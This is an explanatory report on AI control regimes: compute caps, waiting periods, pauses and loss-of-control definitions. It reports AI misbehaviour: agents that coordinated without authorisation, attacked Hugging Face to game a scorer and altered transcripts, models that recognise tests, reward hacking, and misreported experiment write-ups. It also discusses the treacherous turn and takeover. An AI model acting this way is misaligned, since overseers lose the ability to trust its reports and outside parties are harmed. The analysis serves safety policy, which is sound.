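# Whether strict control of AI can slow development and still prevent loss of control if a system outsmarts its restrictions

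## What strict AI control is and what it is meant to prevent

Strict control of artificial intelligence (AI) means limiting how companies build AI systems and how people use them. The rules, checks and powers that do this make up a control regime. A company can impose one on itself, a government can impose one by law, and states can agree on one among themselves. Supporters of strict control expect it to delay more dangerous systems and to keep people in charge of the systems that already exist. A rule may delay progress by years and still fail to keep people in charge if a system turns out to be more capable than its overseers believed.

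### Frontier models, compute and recursive self-improvement

The leading AI systems are general-purpose models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or operate a computer. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Developers train a model by adjusting the strengths of the connections in a large network until its outputs improve. Because nobody writes out the rules the model follows, developers have to test it to find out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of these models as still poorly understood.

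Compute is the chips, and the running time on them, that developers need to train and operate a model. The same experts report that the compute, data and skilled labour needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is an obvious thing for a regulator to limit because chips are physical and countable. But the experts also found that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra compute during use, rather than from larger models alone. A company can therefore develop a more capable system without training a larger model.

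Capability research is work that makes models more capable, as distinct from safety research, which aims to make them reliable and controllable. Much capability research consists of writing code and running experiments, and AI models can now do a good deal of both. When models help to build more capable models, which then do the same, this is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of that year, mainly for this reason. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he has both inside knowledge and a commercial stake. He worries that each gain in capability adds to the labour that produces the next gain, while the people who must understand and check each generation of models work no faster than before.

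### What counts as losing control

Strict AI control is meant to prevent loss of control, which official and expert bodies define differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) defines it more broadly, as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about recovery. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorised constraints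 that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

Suppose a company finds on Monday that it cannot shut down a model on its own servers, and on Thursday it succeeds by cutting the power. Under the Code, the company had lost control for three days. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it had not, provided that there was a clear path to regaining control throughout. Under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, it depends on what the model did in the meantime and whether the company could contain or undo it. If a thief instead copies the model and runs it elsewhere, the company can no longer constrain that copy, but the copy is still under someone's control while the thief commands it.

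A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 defines loss of control more broadly than all of these. Under the wording quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), a system merely behaving contrary to its instructions can count as a loss-of-control scenario. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that loose definitions can lead people to raise false alarms over minor failures and miss the early signs of serious ones. The definitions share a narrower meaning that is adequate here, which is that people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system. The harm that follows and the extent to which people can regain control may vary.

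Stix and colleagues propose a scheme for those degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They placed 12 concrete scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From this they derived three grades. They used economic impact as a crude stand-in for both axes, and they say the boundaries are not exact.

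A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and it stays below the economic threshold at which US agencies treat an event as national. An incident in July 2026 seems to fit this definition. A large group of AI agents from an OpenAI test attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

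*Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The next incident Amodei fears would fit this description. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, with aims no closer to what its developers intended, could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. Stix and colleagues give the example of human extinction.

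Stix and colleagues' scheme sorts events by harm, which can be a late signal. The Institute for Security and Technology sorts them by behaviour instead. Its report lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. It also sets out a warning scale that runs from level 0 (no indicators observed anywhere) to level 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrective measures ineffective). One sign of level 4 is three or more indicators in a single case. An incident that did little damage may therefore be only a deviation under Stix and colleagues' scheme but rank near the top of the institute's scale. The institute's approach is more useful for anyone who wants to act before harm occurs.

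The institute also expects loss of control to come gradually, as models gain influence over decisions and social and economic life. Stix and colleagues left the slow disempowerment of humanity out of their scheme because they judged it too uncertain. A regime designed around sudden escapes could miss it.

### Rules for the builder and rules for the running system

The rules in a control regime apply either to the company building a model or to the model itself. *Builder rules* limit what the company may train, with how much compute, and how soon. They include compute caps, which limit the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research, and waiting periods, which delay the use of a new model to improve future ones. *System rules* apply while the model runs and determine what it may access, who monitors it, and who can stop it.

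The Code's list of risk sources similarly separates a model's capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight or automate AI research, from its affordances, meaning its access to tools, computing power or physical systems, and the degree of human oversight over it. Builder rules mostly limit which capabilities are developed, while system rules limit affordances.

Stix and colleagues give practical advice almost entirely about where a system is used and what it is allowed to do, because researchers still understand too little about how capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They advise an operator to ask whether the setting is high-stakes, to withhold any tool the task does not need, and to grant only the permissions the system needs to do the job. This is sensible given how little is known, but the gap in understanding remains. An operator who grants a tool is supposed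 to consider every action it makes possible, and a system more capable than the operator believes may find an action the operator never considered. Stix and colleagues add that a highly advanced system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more access.

A system's cleverness therefore directly tests system rules. For example, a rule that a model may not reach the internet holds only as long as the barrier withstands everything the model does. Engineers designed that barrier using their own estimate of the model's abilities, and if the estimate was too low, the rule can fail at once, possibly without anyone noticing. If a rule instead bars a company from training a larger model before next spring, the forbidden model cannot break the rule because it does not exist. People may still break the rule by cheating or weaken it by lobbying.

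But builder rules still depend on knowing what has been built, since many apply only to models measured above some level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models also distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations more often than a year earlier, according to the report, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection. Suppose a waiting period covers every model that can do a research engineer's work unaided. If a model with this ability scores just below the threshold, the waiting period never begins, and the company can use the model to help build its successor the same week without breaking the rule.

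A limit on the next model also does nothing about the models already running. Once models carry out capability research, rules on builders and rules on systems become less separate, because a model working on its successor is a running system inside the builder. It may write the code, and even the records, that the company uses to show it has kept to its compute cap. If the system rules on that model fail, the builder rules can fail too.

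### How the question became practical policy

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, since nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown would be useful only for a short time, after models become capable enough to learn from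 and before they become too capable to control.

The proposal came back from inside the industry in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also argued that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which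 frontier models gain capability, without necessarily stopping.

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, when he called for the slowdown itself. His essay sets out three steps, which need not follow strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, a continuing view of its safety practices and its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
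2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Most of these commitments apply to AI developers. Evaluators are included because the other commitments are worth little if nobody outside a company can see what it has built.

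Rivals agreed within hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI, according to *AI三大死敌罕见联手！* (roughly, "AI's three great enemies in a rare alliance"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

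Speaking in Ireland the next day, President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but he was mainly concerned with the American lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he also said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

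David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. This is a fair reply to the first step, and Anthropic had not waited for permission. But it doesn't address the second, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Amodei's point was that some of the agreements that would prevent this are legally difficult without government support.

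Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that the man proposing the terms runs the company that is currently ahead, which is preparing to go public.

The official position had shifted somewhat by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reported that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that such evaluators had started working with Anthropic. He now proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

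## How a system could exceed its restrictions without warning

Embedded evaluators and speed limits help only if someone notices when a model has become more capable than its restrictions allow for. A system could exceed its restrictions unnoticed in at least five ways. Tests may understate what it can do. It may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its capability may rise between two checks. Many agents may manage together what one could not. People may come to depend on a system until they can no longer overrule it, even if its ability has not changed. Some sign would usually come first, but it may come late or people may misread it.

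### Tests that understate what a model can do

A capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given too little time or the wrong tools. Time matters a good deal because current models reason through a problem in writing before they act, and more reasoning usually brings better results. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported from OpenAI's own investigation that before the attack in July 2026, the company had allowed some of its agents amounts of reasoning "far beyond those available for OpenAI's external products". One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. Someone who knew only the public version could easily have underestimated what the model could do in that test.

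In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on choices the evaluators had to make. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. One general reason for such difficulty is that when a model solves nearly every task in a set, its score shows only that its ability lies somewhere above the hardest task. Skilled people then have to write harder tasks, and models keep getting better in the meantime.

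A model that gets halfway through a dangerous task should appear before one that finishes it, but testers who count only finished tasks may see little of this warning. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time finishes the task about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. A fairly modest improvement at each step can therefore take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding, and this can happen between one model and the next. Scoring each step separately would reveal the improvement earlier, if the testers have correctly guessed which steps a model would take.

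### Models that recognise a test

A model can also appear less capable in tests than it is. If it can tell a test from real use, as models increasingly can, it can behave differently in each. It could do this without any plan, if its training rewarded caution in settings that looked like tests and it learned to be cautious in them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more worrying possibility, which he called the treacherous turn. The system he had in mind has aims that conflict with its developers' aims, and it understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. While it is too weak to win an open conflict, it serves its aims best by behaving well. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has that reason to behave well, and it can act on its aims with no earlier sign of trouble. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour while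 a system is weak is poor evidence that it shares its developers' aims, because a system hiding different aims would behave well too. He also thought that experience could mislead people. If smarter systems cause fewer ordinary accidents, people will conclude that smarter systems are safer, and they will still believe this when it is no longer true.

The value of a passed test depends on whether dangerous models behave in this way. Imagine that a company tests 1,000 models, of which 100 (10%) are dangerous. The test passes all the harmless models and misses 30% of the dangerous ones, so 900 harmless and 30 dangerous models pass. Of the 930 that pass, 30 are dangerous, or about 3%. In general, if *p* is the share of models that are dangerous and *m* is the share of those that the test misses, the chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is

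*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If every dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well in it, *m* is 1. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing then stays at *p*, or 10%, so the company learns nothing from a pass. If only half of the dangerous models can do this and the test misses 30% of the others, 65 of the 965 models that pass are dangerous, or just under 7%.

More testing helps only if the dangerous models sometimes fail. A second test whose misses are independent of the first would reduce the share of passing models that are dangerous from 3% to about 1%. If the dangerous models always pass, ten further tests leave that share at 10%. Passing can even be slight evidence that a model is dangerous. If a tenth of the harmless models fail by accident while the dangerous ones deliberately pass, then 100 of the 910 models that pass are dangerous, or 11%.

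The usual reply to Bostrom is that weaker or clumsier systems would give themselves away first. To carry out a treacherous turn, a system has to see that it must hide its aims, hide them well for as long as necessary, and judge correctly when it is strong enough to stop. These abilities probably wouldn't all arrive at once, so before any model deceives perfectly, there should be some that try and do it badly, for example by contradicting themselves or acting against people too early. Companies run many copies of their models, so there should be many such failures, and some should be noticed. In the example, the models that deceive badly are the 70 dangerous ones that fail the test.

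This is a good reply, but it establishes only that there will be signs to observe. What the company does with the 70 failures matters just as much. If it retrains them until they pass, and the retraining removes the danger, 30 dangerous models remain among the 1,000, or 3%. If the retraining only teaches them to pass, all 100 dangerous models remain, or 10%, and every model now has a clean result. OpenAI has faced a similar problem on a smaller scale with reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. Forlini reports that the company says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed, but the count of patched cases does not show how many models stopped reward hacking and how many learned to hide it.

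Bostrom's argument also assumes a lot about the system, above all that it has stable goals that extend beyond its current task. A model without such goals has no reason to wait for a better opportunity to act. If a model does have them, it might give warning by behaving differently in tests than in ordinary use, or by mentioning that it is being tested in the reasoning it writes before acting. Developers can detect the difference in behavior only if they keep and read records of ordinary use, and a model with enough reason to hide its goals would not mention the test.

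### Many agents together

A test of one agent doesn't show what thousands could do. The most serious known case of AI systems going beyond their restrictions involved such a group. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them contacted one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and formed a hierarchy in which some assigned work to others. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. The two groups told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept those answers.

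The attack did little harm, as Amodei says, but OpenAI noticed it late. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert only on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and made this public on 21 July. People still underestimated the attack, generally believing that one or two agents had carried it out, until the investigators published their findings in late August, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

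A developer cannot count on at least one agent in a large group alerting a human, because whatever keeps one copy of a model quiet will probably keep the other copies quiet too. None of the 1,200 agents alerted anyone, and Axios reports that only a handful considered it. If each agent had a 1% chance of alerting a human, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about 6 in a million. But the agents were not independent. They were copies of a couple of models, they read one another's messages, and they treated what the others did as a kind of permission. One agent recognised that attacks on outside systems were beyond its task but went on, giving the reason "peers doing it".

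The activity that led to the attack began in May, and OpenAI later found that unintended communication among its agents had risen sharply during training. The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. But no person or tool was monitoring the agents for group activity and able to alert the researchers in time.

The incident counts as a warning, and on the whole it supports the reply to Bostrom. The agents were clumsy. They left behind more than 70,000 messages and files and attacked a company that noticed. They did conceal some of what they had done, and the investigators found altered passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the agents were trying to get past an automatic scorer, so the concealment is weak evidence of a long-term plan against people. It is better evidence that agents will put a lot of effort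 into looking good to whatever grades them, which is a problem for anyone who relies on those grades.

The attack was already a week old when OpenAI learned of it, so the warning came after the event. More capable agents would have done the damage by then. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

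OpenAI responded by slowing its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, Axios reports. In *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (roughly, "'AI will slip out of control': developers begin to brake"), 親松 (2026) reported for the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi that OpenAI had deliberately delayed its next generation of models in August over cybersecurity concerns. "We never want to be in a situation again where we underestimate the AI," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

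### Capability that rises between checks

A test measures a model, or a company's models, on the day of the test. Suppose engineers build barriers with enough margin for eight months of progress at last year's pace, and evaluators test the models every six months. This works at that pace, but if progress doubles in speed, the margin lasts only four months. For the last two months before each test, the models may then be able to get past the barriers, even though nobody has broken a rule or skipped a test.

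METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The assessors spent 11 weeks on company data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

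The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers cannot check the reasoning. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, but does accept access to their models and free use of them.

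A "well-specified" task has a clear right answer. Much real work isn't well-specified, but getting through a technical barrier is, because an attempt either succeeds or fails. The evidence for acceleration is therefore strongest for the kind of ability that barriers have to withstand.

If the pace really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three to double the total from two units to four. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the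 two equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to perhaps 10 because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. People are not very good at judging their own productivity, so the two numbers may agree partly by luck. If the acceleration keeps compounding, she says, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert.

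*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment that seems to point the other way. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training method without internet access. The experiment compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that probably had seen the published method did better but still fell short of it.

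These findings are compatible because Epoch AI tested whether a model could replace a research team from the first idea to the final result, while METR estimated how fast a company moves when human researchers use models every day. Models can make researchers much faster long before they can replace them, so capability can rise quickly between checks even while people still supply the best ideas. Epoch AI's experiment is evidence against the view that AI research already runs without people, but it covers only one method and models that are no longer the newest. Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast.

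They also found that neither model's account of its work could be trusted. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their own records show they knew this would inflate the result. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repetitions out of its write-up, and Claude Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. An evaluator who relies on such write-ups could badly overestimate or underestimate how fast a company is moving.

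In principle this is the easiest of the five dangers to see coming, because companies measure their own progress all the time. But outsiders get only some of the measurements and get them late, and a company may be slow to draw conclusions from its own results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

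The faster AI progresses, the shorter the period in which models are clumsy and detectable, and experts disagree widely about how fast progress will become. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, expects that period to be very short. He told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a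 year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that within three years, AI models using a fixed stock of compute will speed up research enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who argued the other side, put the chance above 50%. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop is possible but thinks there is too little evidence to expect it to last long. His median date for full automation is 2040.

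Christiano and Erdil are estimating different things, since someone can expect rapid progress and still doubt that it will end in a takeover. But even Erdil's lower number should worry anyone who schedules checks, because it implies at least a one in ten chance that a decade of progress will happen between two tests six months apart. If his median is right instead, developers will have many years to catch clumsy systems and learn from them. Christiano thinks they may have only months, and that the signs have already appeared. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he said the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". He is less worried that no warning will come than that there will be no time left to act on it.

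### Dependence

People can lose control of a system without underestimating it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from earlier work between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it meaningfully. The paper's approach comes from safety-critical engineering, where a system counts as safe only while a controller keeps it within set limits. Control in this sense can fail even when every part works as its makers intended.

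In a hypothetical case, an electricity company installs an AI system that recommends how to balance the grid, and an engineer has to approve each recommendation. In the first year the engineers reject one in ten. The system is good, so by the third year they reject one in two hundred, and the company cuts the control room from forty people to eight. By the sixth year the remaining staff have never balanced the grid by hand. They are still allowed to reject any recommendation, but they cannot work out a better one, and switching the system off would cause a blackout. The company has in practice lost control, so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

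A falling rejection rate is an unreliable warning because it looks the same whether the system is improving or the engineers have stopped checking, and a manager has good reason to assume the system is improving. A better warning would come from running the grid by hand one day a month to see whether the staff still can. This costs money and makes the service worse for that day, so companies tend to drop the exercise once things have gone well for a while.

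The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) reports that troubling behaviour already appears in systems in ordinary use, and that people often dismiss it as "glitches". On the institute's warning scale, the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what has happened. At the electricity company, they become a little less able to do so each time an engineer leaves, and no alarm alerts them to this.

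AI companies are exposed to the same process. The investigators of the July incident had so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents to make sense of them, and Axios reports that these agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. If Anthropic's staff are right that its models make them about 12 times as productive, the company would lose roughly a year of work at the old pace by taking a suspect model out of service for a month.

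## How much limits on compute and AI-assisted research slow development

Capability research needs compute and, increasingly, the labour of AI models, so limiting either should slow it down. Several proposed rules for AI builders would do this deliberately. Estimates of the delay from the limits now under discussion range from a few days to about a year. Most of the detailed proposals and estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and argues for slowing it.

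### What each limit restricts

A full pause is the bluntest limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a version in which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models) for outside customers. They could not train frontier models or run experiments, and any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. Inspectors would only have to check that no compute was being used to train or improve a model. The group thinks the US government could order such a pause today with almost no preparation, but recommends it only as a stopgap. During the pause, engineers could still make inference cheaper, and companies might generate training data to use later.

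A compute cap lets capability research continue on a smaller scale. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting it to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, with the rest going mainly to customers and safety research. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested minimum shares for other uses instead, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research.

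To enforce either version, an inspector has to know what each job on the chips was for. This is difficult because much research improves both safety and capability. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful.

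A waiting period restricts which models may help with research but does not limit compute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quotes a proposal by Amodei that would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use such a model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. The company could still sell the new model and continue its research with older ones. An inspector would need to see who was using the new model inside the company and for what, and check that staff were not getting the same help from the public version or a competitor's model.

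The AI Futures Project has also proposed a much longer wait that would apply to every model, regardless of capability. No model could do or assist AI research until nine months after it finished training. An inspector would need to know when each model finished training and to decide which of a newer model's activities counted as AI research. The group argues that people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid could accept this rule, because if they are right it will slow development very little.

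Postponing a training run is the least restrictive limit, because the company delays training one new model while its staff keep running experiments and improving their methods. An inspector has to confirm that the run is not taking place in any of the company's data centres, including undeclared ones.

### Verified compute disclosure

A company could evade any of these limits by doing the forbidden work on chips that inspectors don't monitor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that nearly every proposal for pacing AI development needs companies to report regularly how they use their compute and outside auditors to check the reports.

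Larsen and Dean break the process into three steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip, the hours and the model involved.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. They also convert hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute stood idle.
3. The company publishes the share that went to each use.

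In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on safety and other research that does not advance capabilities, and 4% on classifiers that check for misuse. Another 7% is idle. After the company shifts its compute, capability research gets 19%, customers get 51%, and the other research and the classifiers get 11% each. Larsen and Dean also track any customer conversations that the company later uses for training, since these contribute to capabilities.

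They count a job as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also serves safety. They admit that they can't draw the line precisely, but argue that its exact position matters little as long as the work they don't count as capability research can't advance capabilities much. That may be hard to guarantee. For instance, a safety team that works out why a model loses track of long tasks also learns something about how to improve its performance on them.

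An auditor has to check that the company uses its visible chips as it claims and that it has no hidden ones. The second check requires an inventory of the company's chips, including any it rents. The auditor needs this check even for rules that do not mention compute, because a company can break a waiting period by running the new model on a cluster missing from the inventory.

### From compute to research speed

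Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple equation for how fast a company's capability research moves:

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

Here *F* is the capability of the company's best model. It runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *K* is the company's total compute, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The function φ(*F*) is how productive research is when assisted by a model of capability *F*, and the exponent ε is how strongly research speed responds to compute. A compute cap lowers *x*, and a full pause sets it to zero. A waiting period does not change *x*, but researchers must use an older model, so φ takes that model's value.

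Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that research speed grows with compute raised to the power ε, and sets ε at 1/2. In Gan's scenario, a company normally spends 50% of its compute on capability research, and the minimum shares of 70% and 25% would leave only 5% for it. This tenfold cut would slow research by a factor of 10^(1/2), or about 3.2. Nobody knows ε precisely, and the same cut would slow research tenfold if ε were 1 but only twofold if it were 0.3.

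The factor of 3.2 applies only at the moment of the cut, because Gan assumes that a company's total compute doubles every six months. After about 20 months, a company limited to 5% has as much research compute as it had before. In this scenario, capability goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months at full speed. Solving the equation with a 5% share gives about 33 months, or 1.8 times as long.

Growing compute also weakens a pause. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start of the 18 months and then returns to its usual 50% share. It now has four times as much compute, so its research runs twice as fast as it would have a year earlier, and it reaches the end only about 5 months late. Gan shows that if the company returned with an eighth of its compute instead of half, it would reach every level of capability exactly 12 months late. A regulator who wants a lasting delay therefore needs to follow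 the pause with a cap.

A rule that makes companies use older models has the most effect late in the process. In Gan's scenario, φ grows tenfold over the 18 months, but only by a factor of about 1.5 in the first nine. If a company that had gone at full speed had to switch to a nine-month-old model, its research would slow by a factor of 1.5 if it did so in month 9 and by a factor of more than 6 in month 18. The AI Futures Project found the same pattern in its own modelling. The pattern is useful because the group thinks slowing down matters most when models are already very capable.

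In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's measure of the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They concluded that its growth is proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grew half as fast, task length would double about every 14 months.

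Whitfill and colleagues derived this from two assumptions. The first is that task length depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the training methods. The second is that better methods come from experiments, which are limited by compute and not by the supply of people or AI models to run them. Their own evidence for the link between compute and task length came from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their methods and differ mainly in compute. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation, but they do not consider this decisive.

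The 2025 forecast concerns how fast compute grows, while Gan's equation concerns how much compute there is. In the forecast, a one-time tenfold cut would not change the long-run growth rate if compute then kept growing as before. It would delay capability by as long as compute takes to grow tenfold, which is about 20 months if compute doubles every six months. Gan's equation gives a fairly similar delay of 15 months for the same cut.

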